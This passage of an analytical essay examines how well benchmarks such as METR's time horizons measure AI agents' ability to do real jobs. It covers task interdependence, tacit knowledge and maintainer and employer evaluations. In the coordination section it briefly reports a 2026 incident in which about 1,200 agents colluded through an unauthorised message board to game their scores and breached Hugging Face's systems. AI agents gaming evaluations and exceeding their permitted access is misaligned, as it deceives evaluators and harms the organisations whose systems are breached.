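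A commenter on shash42's post defended the trend by saying that it covers six years and that other data sets also show exponential growth. Transformer published a reply to this defence from Nathan Witkin, who wrote its essay *Against the METR graph*. He says the other data sets are not independent evidence, because many of their human times are guesses by annotators, their tasks are also unrealistic, and AI companies train hard for all of them. The objection is stronger against the individual horizons than against the trend, since errors would have to keep growing as models improve to produce a false exponential trend. Witkin's points about training and guesswork explain how that could happen but don't show that it did.

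Witkin's main complaint in the essay is that METR's tasks are unrealistic. METR largely agrees, saying that real work is messier than its tasks and that agents do substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole than when a program scores it. Scoring by program also affects the human times, because a baseliner can stop once the work will pass, which may be well before a colleague would accept it.

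Moss (2026), in *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, argues that METR overstates 80% horizons about tenfold because it ignores how much tasks of the same length vary in difficulty. For example, an agent might succeed on 80% of attempts at a typical half-hour task. If half of all half-hour tasks are easier than that and half are harder, by equal amounts on the logistic scale, the agent might succeed on 97% of attempts at the easy ones and 35% at the hard ones, an average of only 66%. The hard tasks lower the average more than the easy tasks raise it because the success rate cannot go above 100%.

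The arithmetic is right, but it may not apply to METR's figures. A commenter on Moss's post points out that METR fits its curve directly to the passes and failures. In the example, METR would fit the curve to the observed 66%, so the curve's shape already reflects the variation in difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian's results support this point. Their model explicitly includes the variation and averages over it, yet for the strongest AIs it gives almost the same success curves as METR's formula. Moss also accepts that the correction would change forecasts by no more than about a year.

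Other critics ask why agents succeed on some long tasks and fail on shorter ones. *Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon* suggests several causes, including poor baselines and tasks that have changed since people were timed on them. For example, if a task relies on a website that has since changed its layout, the recorded human time is for a different version of the task than the one the agent attempts.

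*The "Length" of "Horizons"* goes further and questions whether task length describes ability even in humans. Isaac Newton was extraordinarily productive, but it would be odd to explain this by saying he had a long time horizon. METR's tasks would miss what was unusual about Newton, since they are problems that hired professionals can finish, and anyone who finishes them passes. This limits what the tasks cover, but human time still orders ordinary software tasks by difficulty fairly well.

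### The trend, the ranking and the number

The exponential trend is well supported. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute it, and their work gives an unexpected reason to trust it. Their estimates of the AIs' abilities, once rescaled to fit METR's chart, matched METR's horizons almost exactly (R² = 0.996, where 1 would be a perfect match) and more closely than their own horizon estimates did. METR's chart is in effect a chart of general ability at software tasks, with its axis labeled in minutes and hours. Someone who doubts those labels can still accept that ability has risen steadily, although an ability scale has no natural unit either.

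The speed of the trend is less certain, mostly because it depends on which tasks are chosen. Revising the task set shortened the doubling time for models since 2023 by about 20%, a larger effect than any of ErnestScribbler's changes to the human times had.

It also depends on what counts as success. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* replaces the fixed 50% with the baseliners' own success rate, which falls as tasks get longer, and looks for the longest task on which an AI is at least as reliable as people. That length doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for METR's 50% horizon over the same period. Much of the difference arises because the success rates of AIs and people both fall with task length. When two curves slope downward at similar angles, raising one slightly moves their crossing point a long way. If AIs' success falls 1.4 times as steeply as people's, each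 doubling of the 50% horizon moves the crossing point by 3.5 doublings, which is about the ratio between the two figures. The measure is useful, but it depends heavily on the baseliners' failures, some of which may only show that a contractor lost interest.

The ranking of models depends least on human time. All the agents attempt largely the same tasks, so rescaling the times changes the gaps between models but seldom their order. Claude Opus 4.6 stays ahead of Opus 4.5, whose horizon is about five hours, even when the public tasks are excluded. METR's confidence intervals often overlap, but this does not mean that the order is unknown. METR calculates each model's interval separately, and two models that attempt the same unrepresentative tasks share most of the resulting error. The ranking is for METR's kind of software work, however, and a model that leads there can trail in other work.

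The absolute number of hours is the weakest of the three:

| Change or possible error | Effect on the 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Another reasonable curve in place of METR's | Up to 35% lower for recent models |
| Correction for random errors in human times | About 30% lower for the strongest models, but possibly 0–60% |
| Failed human attempts taken into account | 28–47% higher |
| All human times wrong in the same direction | Up to 2.3 times higher or lower |
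| A different sample of tasks | Often 2 times higher or lower |

Barry considers the sample of tasks the largest source of uncertainty, and calls human time a "very imperfect proxy" for difficulty. Some of the errors may offset one another. Lowering Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon by 30% for random errors and then raising it by 28–47% for failed attempts gives roughly 11 to 12 hours. If all the human times are off in the same direction, no such correction is available. A 2.3-fold error could put the true horizon as low as 5 hours or as high as 28, but would leave unexplained most of the 33-fold gap that Naam found between benchmark horizons and OpenAI's internal ones.

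## Can a job be tested one task at a time?

The formula for an agent's share of a job adds up the agent's results on separate tasks. The sum is right only if each task can succeed or fail without affecting the others. In most jobs the tasks have some *interdependence*, the degree to which one task's inputs, timing or success depend on other tasks or people. An agent could therefore pass a separate test of each task in a job and still be unable to do the job.

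### How analysts take a task apart

The usual method for dividing a task is hierarchical task analysis, which British psychologists developed in the 1960s to train operators in steel and petrochemical plants. Time-and-motion study was little help there because the work was varied and mostly mental. Annett (2003), one of those psychologists, explains in *Hierarchical Task Analysis* that the analyst begins with goals instead of actions because people may reach the same goal in different ways on different days.

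The analyst first agrees with managers and workers on the task's goal and what evidence would show success. The analyst then splits the goal into subgoals, and those into smaller ones, so that the parts cover the whole without overlapping. Each part is an *operation*, with a goal, a signal to start, an action and feedback that confirms success. In hammering a nail, the signal is that the nail sticks out, the action is a blow, and the feedback is that the nail is flush with the wood.

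For each group of subgoals, the analyst also writes a *plan*, a rule for which to carry out and when. It may be a fixed order, a choice between alternatives or an instruction to do two things at once. The analyst then checks the result with people who know the work, identifies the operations most likely to cause trouble and proposes a remedy, such as training or a new design.

An analyst could go on dividing operations forever, so the method has a stopping rule:

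stop when p × c is acceptably low

Here p is the probability that the worker fails at the operation and c is the cost of the failure. Suppose a cashier keys in a wrong price once in 200 items and the average error costs the shop 40 pence. The expected loss is 0.2 pence per item, and the analyst can stop dividing the operation. If the cashier also accepts one forged £50 note for every 200 notes taken, the expected loss is 25 pence per note. The analyst would then divide "check the note" into feeling the paper, finding the watermark and so on.

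Since p depends on the worker, the right level of detail does too. Annett notes that a training course for novices needs a finer analysis than a new procedure for experts. An agent may fail at operations that no cashier gets wrong, so an analysis written for people can be too coarse for agents. Several of the OECD's experts made the same complaint about the task descriptions they were given.

Annett's main example, a supermarket checkout, shows why the plans matter. The cashier can enter a price in four ways: scanning the item's bar code, using a bar-code sheet for weighed goods, keying in an item code or typing in the price. Under the plan for choosing between them, the cashier checks whether the goods are loose, whether the bar code is missing and whether it fails to scan. Each kind of payment also has its own operations. If a card is refused, the plan is for the cashier to go back and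 ask how else the customer would like to pay. Another plan covers what to do if something spills on the conveyor.

Suppose a test developer turns each checkout operation into a test item, such as "scan this tin", "take this card payment", "take this cash payment" and "clean the conveyor". An agent running an automated checkout passes them all. Then a real customer's card is refused, and the agent keeps retrying it while milk leaks over the conveyor. The agent can take cash and clean, but the test didn't measure whether it could decide when to do either, because each item specified which operation to perform.

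HPOG's *What is Task Analysis*, a fact sheet for the oil and gas industry, has analysts look for failures in the goal, plans and preconditions as well as the steps. A worker may carry out every step correctly but pursue the wrong goal, or may have no trained person available to help.

Hierarchical task analysis is slow and hard to learn. Annett describes a study in which students analysed how to make a cup of tea or paint a door, and most did poorly, particularly at building the hierarchy. O\*NET doesn't make the work faster, because it lists an occupation's tasks without their order or the plans for carrying them out.

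### Pooled, sequential and reciprocal work

The plan shows how operations fit together for one worker. To describe how tasks fit together across an organisation, Barres, Barton and colleagues (2026), in *Harder Than the Task*, use three forms of interdependence that the organisation theorist James Thompson distinguished in 1967:

| Form | How the tasks are connected | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled | Each task stands alone and the results add up | Three clerks answer customers at three desks |
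| Sequential | One task's output is the next task's input | A physician orders a drug, a pharmacist checks the order and a nurse gives the dose |
| Reciprocal | Each task's output changes the other task | A lawyer drafts a contract while negotiating its terms |

Suppose an agent succeeds at each of ten tasks 90% of the time. In pooled work, where each result counts separately, it produces nine good results out of ten on average, so adding up the tasks describes its work well. If the tasks form a sequence in which all ten must succeed, it completes the sequence only 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). To complete the sequence 90% of the time, it would need to succeed at each task about 99% of the time.

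The 35% figure assumes that failures on different tasks are independent. If the agent either completes all ten tasks or fails all ten, it completes the whole job 90% of the time. If it fails exactly one task in every attempt, it never completes the job. The agent has the same ten scores in all three cases, so testing the tasks separately cannot show which case applies.

Reciprocal work is even harder to test one task at a time, because the result of one task can change what the next requires. A developer can test contract drafting by fixing the terms in advance, but this leaves out the other side's response to the first draft, which determines what the second draft should contain in a real negotiation.

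### The weakest task

Economists have a well-known model of work in which everything must go right. Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, named it after the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger, though the shuttle's thousands of other components included many that worked. Most failures cost less than that. Clothes with slight flaws sell at half price, and bad marketing can ruin a company with an excellent product. In simplified form, the model is:

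expected value = V × q1 × q2 × … × qn

V is the value of a flawless product and each q is the chance that one task succeeds. The expected value can be no higher than V times the lowest q. If nine tasks always succeed and the tenth succeeds half the time, the expected value is half of V. Improving one task also adds more value when the others are more reliable. Raising one task from 90% to 100% adds 3.9% of V if the other nine are at 90%, but 9.1% if they are at 99%.

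In their 2026 working paper *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb apply this to a worker with a fixed amount of time. When a machine takes over some tasks, the worker can spend longer on the rest and do them better. For example, a worker with eight hours for four tasks might do each at 80% quality, which multiplies to 41% for the whole job. If an agent does two of the tasks at 75% and the worker uses the extra time to raise the other two to 95%, the whole rises to 51%. An employer who compared the agent and the worker one task at a time would have rejected the agent, because it was worse at both of its tasks.

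Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, add the order of the steps. A data scientist might define a question, find data, analyse them, draft a report and present it. AI can do several neighbouring steps as a *chain*, and a person checks only the final output. If the output is wrong, the AI tries again, so the expected checking time is:

expected time = time for one check / (q1 × q2 × … × qn)

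Suppose one check of the report takes 30 minutes and the AI gets each step right 90% of the time. The expected checking time is 33 minutes if the AI only drafts the report and 37 minutes if it also does the analysis. Suppose also that the data scientist could do the analysis in 45 minutes but would need 60 minutes to check the AI's analysis separately. Considered alone, the analysis should stay with the data scientist, but as part of the chain it adds only four minutes of checking, so the employer gives it to the AI.

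This saving assumes that checking a report takes no longer when the AI also did the analysis behind it. That is doubtful, because a mistake in combining two datasets can produce a plausible chart.

If the assumption holds, the arrangement of tasks matters as well as their number. Demirer and colleagues compare lecturing with tutoring. A lecturer does the background reading and prepares slides and examples in one block beforehand, and could delegate the whole block. A tutor does similar work between questions to a student, so there is no block to delegate.

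Demirer and colleagues looked for chains in practice by having a language model order the tasks in each O\*NET occupation and matching the tasks to records of what people did with Claude. They repeated the analysis on 525 groups of business processes whose order practitioners had written down. The tasks done with AI came in runs averaging 1.45 tasks in the occupations and 1.16 in the business processes, both longer than expected by chance. With controls for the type of occupation or activity, a task was four to six percentage points more likely to involve AI if the task next to it did. This pattern fits the theory but is weak evidence for chains, because more than half of the runs in the occupations contained a single task, and records of people using Claude for two neighbouring tasks don't show that they skipped the check in between.

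### When people redesign the work

The O-ring argument assumes that the connections between tasks are fixed, but employers can change them. A hospital can issue a standing order that lets nurses give a common painkiller without waiting for a physician. An employer can also add a check after every task. If someone catches and repairs each bad result before the next task starts, the ten-task sequence always succeeds and needs one repair on average. The sequence then behaves like pooled work, but it requires ten checks.

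Separating tasks also adds handoffs, which take time because the next worker has to learn what has happened so far. Demirer and colleagues point out that how much time depends on where the break comes. A signed-off specification is easy to pass on, but someone who takes over half-finished work has to reconstruct what the last person was thinking. A professor is paid more than a cleaner, but finding and instructing someone else to wipe the board in the middle of a lecture would cost more than having the professor do it.

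In *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle*, Garicano, Li and Wu argue that the effect of AI on an occupation depends both on which tasks AI can do and on how costly the tasks are to separate. A talk summary from Princeton's Bendheim Center for Finance lists three things that can hold a job together: a need to synchronise actions, knowledge from one task that helps with another, and results that an employer can only measure together. Its example is radiology, where the same person talks to patients, consults surgeons and decides hard cases. Radiologists remain among the best-paid specialists, and hiring is at a record level, despite Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 warning that AI would displace them.

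Redesign can also broaden jobs. According to *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, automation splits a job when the machine has standardised interfaces, but can broaden it when running the machine requires the jobholder's knowledge of the context. EIG's *The Last Ten Per Cent* adds that the tasks left to people may grow, or that new tasks may replace those that disappear.

These replies weaken the O-ring argument as a forecast, because a job that an agent cannot do today may be redesigned by next year. But they do not make it safe to test tasks separately, because the redesigned job will include new work, such as checking the agent's output and handing it on, that was not in the task inventory from which the developer chose the test.

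### Which tasks can an agent take over whole?

Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño (2026), in *The Delegation Divide*, looked for tasks that a worker could already hand over completely to an agent. They had two language models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, rate all 18,796 task statements in O\*NET against what publicly available agents could do in October 2026. When the models disagreed, they used the lower rating.

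| Rating | Share of tasks |
|---|---|
| The agent has no meaningful role | 25.9% |
| A person does the task and the AI assists | 24.1% |
| The agent does substantial parts, but a person must do an essential step or review the work | 47.6% |
| The agent does the whole task | 2.4% |

Full delegation was most likely for tasks that take a person about 12 minutes. On the study's fitted curve, the odds were about a third as high for a one-minute task and a twelfth as high for an eight-hour one. Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño explain that very short tasks are often moments within a physical or personal activity, which an agent cannot do separately. Long tasks tend to include judgement, coordination or a signature, and a single step that needs a person rules out full delegation. The lower odds for long tasks therefore partly reflect the O-ring argument, which is built into the rating scale.

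Full delegation is most common for tasks that take 12 minutes, but even at that length most tasks need a person. The 12 minutes is therefore not a time horizon, and its resemblance to the internal horizon that Naam's comparison implied for OpenAI is a coincidence.

The same models estimated the minutes in the same response as the rating, so the curve may reflect how quick and easy the tasks sound. A group of people led by one of the two authors rated 300 of the tasks without seeing the models' answers, and their ratings agreed well with the models' (kappa 0.85), but the comparison did not cover the minutes. The two models' ratings also differed a good deal. Weighted by employment, 35% of the world's work is at least partly delegable according to Sonnet's ratings, and 51% according to Haiku's.

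The barriers the study recorded are more informative about interdependence. In office occupations, the most frequent barrier was access, meaning that the task needed systems, data or places an agent would not normally reach. The models flagged this barrier for 64% of professionals' work and 74% of managers', weighted by importance and frequency. But they rated each task without seeing the rest of the job, so their ratings cannot show whether two tasks would be easier to hand over together.

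### What a long benchmark task leaves out

METR does not count a set of separable problems as one long task, so the later steps in its long tasks depend on the earlier ones. For example, an agent that speeds up a share-trading tool has to decide what to try next, and an early mistake can spoil everything after it. An eight-hour task therefore tests the agent's plan as well as the individual operations, which eight separate one-hour tasks would not.

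However, the agent controls every step, and Barres and colleagues call arranging one's own steps planning. They use "coordination" only for work divided among several people or agents. They give the example of a human resources employee who must work out staff members' service dates after a merger. The calculation is trivial, but the information is spread across a handbook, the merger agreement, a consultant, a benefits administrator and former employees. Some of it conflicts, some is confidential, and the employee has a deadline. A benchmark that supplied all the right documents at the start would reduce the task to a few minutes of arithmetic.

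Barres and colleagues looked for such conditions in 522 prominent benchmarks. They had a language model read each benchmark's paper or web page and record whether its tasks involved any of six features of organisational work, such as interdependence, scattered information or divided authority. Only 118 (23%) had any of the six. Nineteen involved interdependence with other people or agents, and only two of those involved colleagues in an organisation. Neither GDPval nor the Remote Labor Index, a benchmark of remote freelance work, had any of the six features. A benchmark may contain more than its paper describes, so the true figures could be somewhat higher. The share of benchmarks with at least one feature rose from one of the 49 published before 2023 to a third of those published in 2026.

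Even benchmarks set in a simulated company usually test each task separately. *WorkWorlds* (2026) points out that in two earlier benchmarks, each task creates or resets its own environment. If the agent misplaces a file during one task, the file is back in its folder for the next, so the agent never has to work with the results of mistakes it made in earlier tasks.

Tests need separate scores for how well agents share resources and hand off work, because a team can do both badly and still finish the task. *CoCoBench* (2026) tests groups of agents on household activities, such as preparing food with only one knife or passing objects across a table. Separately from task completion, it counts how often agents reach for the knife at the same time, how often the table overflows, and how often the next agent is left waiting.

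Agents have had trouble with this kind of work. In *CooperBench* (January 2026), coding agents that worked together did much worse than a single agent given the same total workload. That result may already be out of date. Barres and colleagues cite an incident in July 2026 in which about 1,200 agents coordinated through an unauthorised message board to game their scores, and eventually breached the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. But those agents shared a goal, whereas colleagues in different departments often have different goals.

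Interruptions and delays are also rare in benchmarks. Only 34 of the 522 involved timing, such as a deadline or a wait for someone's reply, and 45 had conditions that changed while the agent worked. METR's tasks are typical in this respect, since they involve no other people who could delay or interrupt the agent.

The most direct evidence that other people make a task harder for agents comes from τ²-bench, a customer-service benchmark whose first author also led the survey. Agents succeed substantially less often when they have to guide a customer through some of the steps than when they can do everything themselves. The customer is played by a language model, which may be more or less patient than a real customer. METR could make a similar comparison with one of its own tasks by moving half of the necessary files to a simulated colleague who takes an hour to reply.

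## Tacit skill and knowledge of the workplace

In Barres and colleagues' example, a human resources employee has to choose between contradictory documents. An employee with fifteen years in the department may know that the benefits administrator's older dates are usually wrong, but may never have had a reason to say so. No task inventory would list that knowledge. A benchmark developer could interview the employee and still not hear about it, and an agent given every document would have to guess which date is right.

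### Knowing more than we can tell

Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, thought that all skilled work depends on tacit knowledge. "We can know more than we can tell," he wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966). People can pick out a friend's face from a thousand others but cannot say how they do it. In *Personal Knowledge* (1958), he gave the example of cyclists, who steer toward the side they are starting to fall to. Polanyi worked out that, for a given lean, the sharpness of the curve must be inversely proportional to the square of the speed. Few cyclists know this rule, and learning it would not keep anyone upright.

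Polanyi explained tacit skill in terms of attention. Someone hammering a nail watches the nail and relies on the feel of the handle without thinking about it. A pianist who starts to think about individual fingers may have to stop playing. To describe a skill, an expert has to attend to details that normally stay in the background, and many of those details do not come to mind.

People leave other knowledge unsaid for more ordinary reasons. In the early 1970s, the sociologist Harry Collins studied British laboratories that were trying to copy a new type of laser. None succeeded from published articles alone, and every laboratory that built a working laser had been in touch with people who already had one. The articles left out details that were secret, details that seemed too obvious to print, and details whose importance the builders themselves did not realise, such as the length of an electrical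 lead. Collins later used the term *relational* tacit knowledge for what people could put into words but happen not to. An employer could give an agent this kind of knowledge in writing if somebody noticed that it was missing.

A written task statement leaves out both tacit skill and knowledge of the workplace. The store clerk's statement about comparing the signature on a cheque with the customer's identification does not specify how much the two signatures can differ before the clerk should refuse the cheque. A clerk who has compared thousands of signatures has a feel for this, and probably expects one written standing at a counter to be untidier than the one on a card. Analysts leave such things out because they need a statement that workers will recognise and can rate, and it does not have to teach a stranger to do the task.

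AI may be able to acquire some tacit knowledge. The economist David Autor argued in 2014 that computers had made little progress on many everyday tasks because people could not state the rules they followed, so programmers could not write them down. He called this "Polanyi's paradox". Current AI models learn from examples instead, and can recognise faces and write grammatical sentences even though few people could explain how they do these things themselves. But the models need relevant examples to learn from. The internet contains an enormous amount of English prose, but nothing about which of a company's benefits administrators makes mistakes.

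### The critical decision method

Cognitive task analysis is a family of methods for finding the judgements behind skilled work. One of the best known is the critical decision method, which Gary Klein, Roberta Calderwood and Donald MacGregor described in 1989. The interviewer asks about one real incident, because experts who describe their work in general terms tend to repeat what textbooks say. The interview often takes about two hours and goes over the same events several times.

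Klein's *Sources of Power* (1998) gives the example of a fire lieutenant who led a crew into a house to put out what looked like an ordinary kitchen fire. They sprayed it with water, but it did not die down as it should have. The lieutenant felt that something was wrong and ordered everyone out. Soon afterwards, the floor they had been standing on collapsed. The main fire was in a basement he had not known about. He attributed his decision to extrasensory perception.

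| Stage of the interview | What the interviewer does | In the house fire |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the incident | Asks for a hard case in which the expert's own decisions mattered | The order to leave the house |
| Build the timeline | Retells the story, puts the events in order and marks each point where the expert could have acted differently or began to see the situation differently | The water fails to work, the lieutenant becomes uneasy, the crew leaves |
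| Probe for cues | Asks what the expert saw, heard and expected at each of those points | The room was too hot for a small kitchen fire, and the fire was too quiet |
| Ask about alternatives | Asks what else the expert considered and what would have changed the decision | Would a beginner have stayed and kept spraying? |

The fire was in the basement, which explains all the cues. Heat was rising through the floor, the floor was muffling the noise, and the crew was spraying water in the wrong place. The lieutenant had noticed that the fire did not fit the usual pattern before he could say why.

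Fire commanders usually seem to decide by recognising a familiar situation. In an earlier study, Klein and colleagues interviewed 26 commanders and identified 156 decision points. At more than 80% of these, the commander recognised the type of situation and acted without comparing options. An analyst who asks a commander to list the options and explain the choice is therefore usually asking about a comparison that didn't happen.

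The method can also find knowledge that a whole profession has not written down. Beth Crandall and Karen Getchell-Reiter used it in 1993 with 17 experienced nurses who cared for premature babies, and asked how they had known that a baby was developing an infection. The nurses had used 70 signs, 25 of which were not mentioned in the medical and nursing literature.

### How much experts leave out

Some of the most careful studies have involved surgeons, because they teach by explaining procedures to trainees. Richard Clark and colleagues (2012) asked ten trauma surgeons how to insert a temporary shunt in a damaged femoral artery, the main artery of the thigh. Four explained it from memory, five had instruments and visual aids, and one was interviewed using cognitive task analysis. The surgeons who relied on memory left out nearly 70% of the necessary decisions. The interview produced a fuller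 account than any of the unaided descriptions.

Maura Sullivan and colleagues (2014) filmed three surgeons teaching an emergency procedure that opens a patient's airway through the neck. The researchers compared the lessons with a master list of 46 items, which they had compiled from interviews with these surgeons and three others.

| Type of item | Average share the surgeons left out |
|---|---|
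| Clinical knowledge | 71% |
| Actions | 51% |
| Decisions | 73% |

The surgeons explained how to carry out an action, rather than just mentioning it, only 13% of the time. In later interviews, they gave 44% of the list unprompted and 66% when prompted by the interviewer's questions, which still left about a third missing.

Asking several experts recovers only some of the missing decisions. If three surgeons each left out 73% of the decisions independently, together they would still miss 39% (0.73³). The actual share is likely to be higher, because all three have probably stopped thinking about the same steps.

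These studies are small, and some of the omissions may not be real. The master list combined the accounts of six surgeons, so a surgeon who did the procedure slightly differently would appear to have forgotten a step. Interviews can also produce wrong explanations. In an experiment by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson (1977), shoppers were asked to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. They picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but they attributed their choice to the stockings' quality, and nobody mentioned position. An expert who answers every question about a past decision may also be giving wrong explanations, so the analyst has to check the answers against what experts do.

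Still, the results suggest a risk in briefing an agent with an experienced employee's written description of the job. The employee would probably leave out more of the decisions than of the actions, and an agent is more likely to need help with the decisions.

### Messy tasks

In their March 2025 paper, Kwa and colleagues also tried to measure how much METR's tasks differ from ordinary work. They counted how many of 16 properties each of the longer tasks had, and called the total its *messiness*. For example, a task was messier if the agent had to find information that the instructions did not point to, if the instructions did not say how the work would be scored, or if a mistake could not be undone.

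The average messiness score was 3.2, and no task scored above 8. Kwa and colleagues estimated that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. For each extra point, agents succeeded about eight percentage points less often than predicted from task length. But they improved over time at about the same rate on messier tasks as on cleaner ones.

The drop of eight percentage points in success per point of messiness cannot be extrapolated to real work. At that rate, going from a messiness score of 3 to 12 would lower success by 72 percentage points, which would put most agents below zero. The messiness score is also an imperfect measure of tacit skill. Tasks with unstated scoring rules require a lot of tacit skill, whereas a mistake that cannot be undone makes work risky even if the instructions are complete. Two tasks with the same score could therefore be messy for entirely different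 reasons.

### Contractors and maintainers

The same 2025 paper includes a small experiment on how familiarity with a project affects the time a task takes. METR paid outside contractors to resolve a few issues (requests for a repair or a new feature) from one of its own code repositories, which the staff who maintained the repository had already resolved. The contractors took between 5 and 18 times as long as the staff.

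That is a large difference between two groups of competent programmers. Some of it must come from explicit knowledge, such as which file to open, and some from a sense of how this code usually goes wrong. The experiment does not separate the two, but it shows that human task times can be misleading when reported without specifying who did the work. A task that takes a contractor two hours would take a maintainer about 7 to 24 minutes.

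Agents' results on these issues fit the contractors' times more closely than the maintainers' times. This is one reason METR compares its baseliners to new hires. METR lists tacit knowledge, previous conversations and familiarity with the code as the main things that real work draws on but its tasks do not.

Part of Naam's 33-fold gap could arise because OpenAI's estimates assume people who know the project. If outsiders were 5 to 18 times slower on the tasks OpenAI estimated, as they were in the experiment, the gap would shrink to roughly two- to sevenfold. The experiment covered only a few issues from one repository, but unfamiliarity with the workplace could plausibly explain more of the gap than the errors in METR's human times do.

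### Passing the tests and being accepted

Programs can check whether code works, but a maintainer also has to keep working with it. In August 2025, METR gave 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects to an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It scored the results with automatic tests that people had written for the tasks, and also *holistically*, by having someone read the work and judge whether the project could accept it.

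The agent passed the tests on 38% of the tasks, but none of its work was ready for the maintainers to accept. The usual faults were that it wrote too few tests of its own, documented its work poorly and did not follow the project's coding standards. METR estimated that repairing a solution that had passed the tests would take 20 to 30 minutes on average, about a third of the time an experienced developer would need for the whole task. The agent had therefore saved some labour on those tasks.

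METR ran a larger comparison in March 2026. Four maintainers of three open-source projects reviewed 296 solutions to problems in SWE-bench Verified, the public benchmark that Kwa and colleagues had used to check their trend. The solutions came from agents released between mid-2024 and late 2025. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the solutions that passed the benchmark's tests.

Maintainers are not perfectly consistent, so METR also showed them human-written solutions that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers rejected about a third of these. The estimate of one half already adjusts for this, but it shows that maintainers' judgments of what they would accept are quite noisy.

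METR did not conclude that the agents were incapable of acceptable work. The agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor whose code breaks a local convention gets a comment from the maintainer, fixes the code and resubmits it. A sentence of feedback might have been enough for the agents to fix many of their rejected solutions. Current agents are also much stronger than the ones METR tested.

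### Judgement in the newest models

Stronger models still have trouble with open-ended work. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks before the model's release. The model solved some that no public model had solved before, and METR could not find the upper limit of its abilities. But it still occasionally misread nuanced instructions. On a separate research task with a looser goal, it chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information. METR thought the model probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks.

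Newsroom America's article describes two judgement tasks in the November update by Kinniment and colleagues. In one, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers scored the designs. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

According to the article, METR's staff considered none of the evaluation designs useful, but newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reached a level that METR called "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Both can be true if the bar is a standard of competence and a useful evaluation is one METR would run. A sound design can still repeat something METR has already done, or test an ability that nobody is worried about. The lack of useful designs matters more for autonomy, because a person would have had to start again. The higher rating shows that models are improving at this kind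 of work too, though Matt Putz of METR expects trends on tasks that are hard to check to remain difficult to establish.

A likely reason for the lag is that developers train models partly by rewarding successful attempts, which works well when a program can immediately check whether an attempt succeeded. A choice of research direction may take months to prove right or wrong, and even then people may disagree. Human researchers also learn from this slow, noisy feedback, but they get some of it from colleagues who have seen more projects fail.

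### Six models at Epoch AI

Epoch AI has tested models on its own work, including planning research and designing graphics. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes the October round, in which staff graded the output against a list of qualities they would expect from an employee. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the items on average. Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work if a person had submitted it.

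The items a model meets may be the easy ones, so a score of 65% does not mean that it is two-thirds of the way to doing the job. The models suggested promising research directions but had trouble turning them into workable experiments. When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models, it allowed them so little text that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then reported those failures as a major finding about the models' abilities, whereas an experienced researcher would probably have suspected the set-up first.

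Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* reports a second round in November with six models, and again none met the standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% on Epoch's work and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and struggled to pick out the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a serious problem for an agent that has to decide when it has finished.

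The result "none on any task" slightly understates what models can do. Once Fable 5.1 could produce acceptable basic charts most of the time, Epoch began to automate that step and removed it from the test. A test that drops tasks when models master them will contain only tasks that models have not mastered. The sample also comes from one small organisation whose staff both wrote the standard and applied it.

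### Missing skill or missing context

These results could mean that agents lack tacit skill, such as the ability to tell a good research question from a dull one, or a real finding from a mistake in the set-up. Or they could mean that agents have the skill but lack context, such as the project's conventions, its history and what the boss dislikes. New employees lack this context too, and employers don't usually treat mistakes in the first week as evidence of incompetence.

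If an agent fails because it lacks context about the workplace, better records and a few weeks of feedback might solve the problem with today's models, but if it lacks the skill, the employer has to wait for a better model.

The results on code fit the second reading fairly well. Contractors were far slower than maintainers, and the agents' unacceptable solutions often broke conventions that a maintainer could have explained. An Epoch result reported by Hong also fits. Two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre but fell short of an employee, as one would expect of a capable worker who has just arrived.

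Other results are hard to explain by missing context. Epoch gave Fable 5.1 many examples of its graphic style, but the model still produced a chart crammed with information, while Epoch's designer drew a simple one. Hong and colleagues say the models are generally weak at picking up patterns from examples. The failed runs in GPT-6 Astra's pilot experiment were in its own data, and identifying their cause required no knowledge of Epoch. A philosophical argument likewise contains most of what a reader needs to judge it.

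The two readings also overlap. People learn a workplace's unwritten rules largely by noticing patterns in examples and corrections, so an agent that is poor at this will still lack context no matter how much material its employer provides. On current evidence, missing context probably explains much of the gap in routine programming and less of the gap in research and design.

### An experiment to tell them apart

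None of these studies gave people and agents the same work both with and without context. An experiment could do this with 100 recent issues from one software project. Skilled programmers from outside the project and an agent would each attempt every issue twice, once with only the issue text and once with full background, including past code reviews, design notes and a maintainer who answers questions. The project's maintainers would then decide which solutions to accept without knowing who wrote them.

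If the maintainers wrote the background material by simply noting down what a newcomer should know, they would probably leave out many of their decisions, as the surgeons did. Using the critical decision method to interview them about hard past issues would recover more.

The results might look like one of these invented cases:

| Case | Outsiders accepted, without and with context | Agent accepted, without and with context | Likely explanation |
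|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50%, then 80% | 50%, then 80% | The agent lacked context |
| B | 50%, then 80% | 50%, then 55% | The agent lacked the skill to use it |
| C | 50%, then 55% | 50%, then 55% | The material left out what mattered |

The experiment needs the human group because the agent's results are identical in cases B and C. A company that tested only the agent could not tell whether the model or the briefing was at fault.

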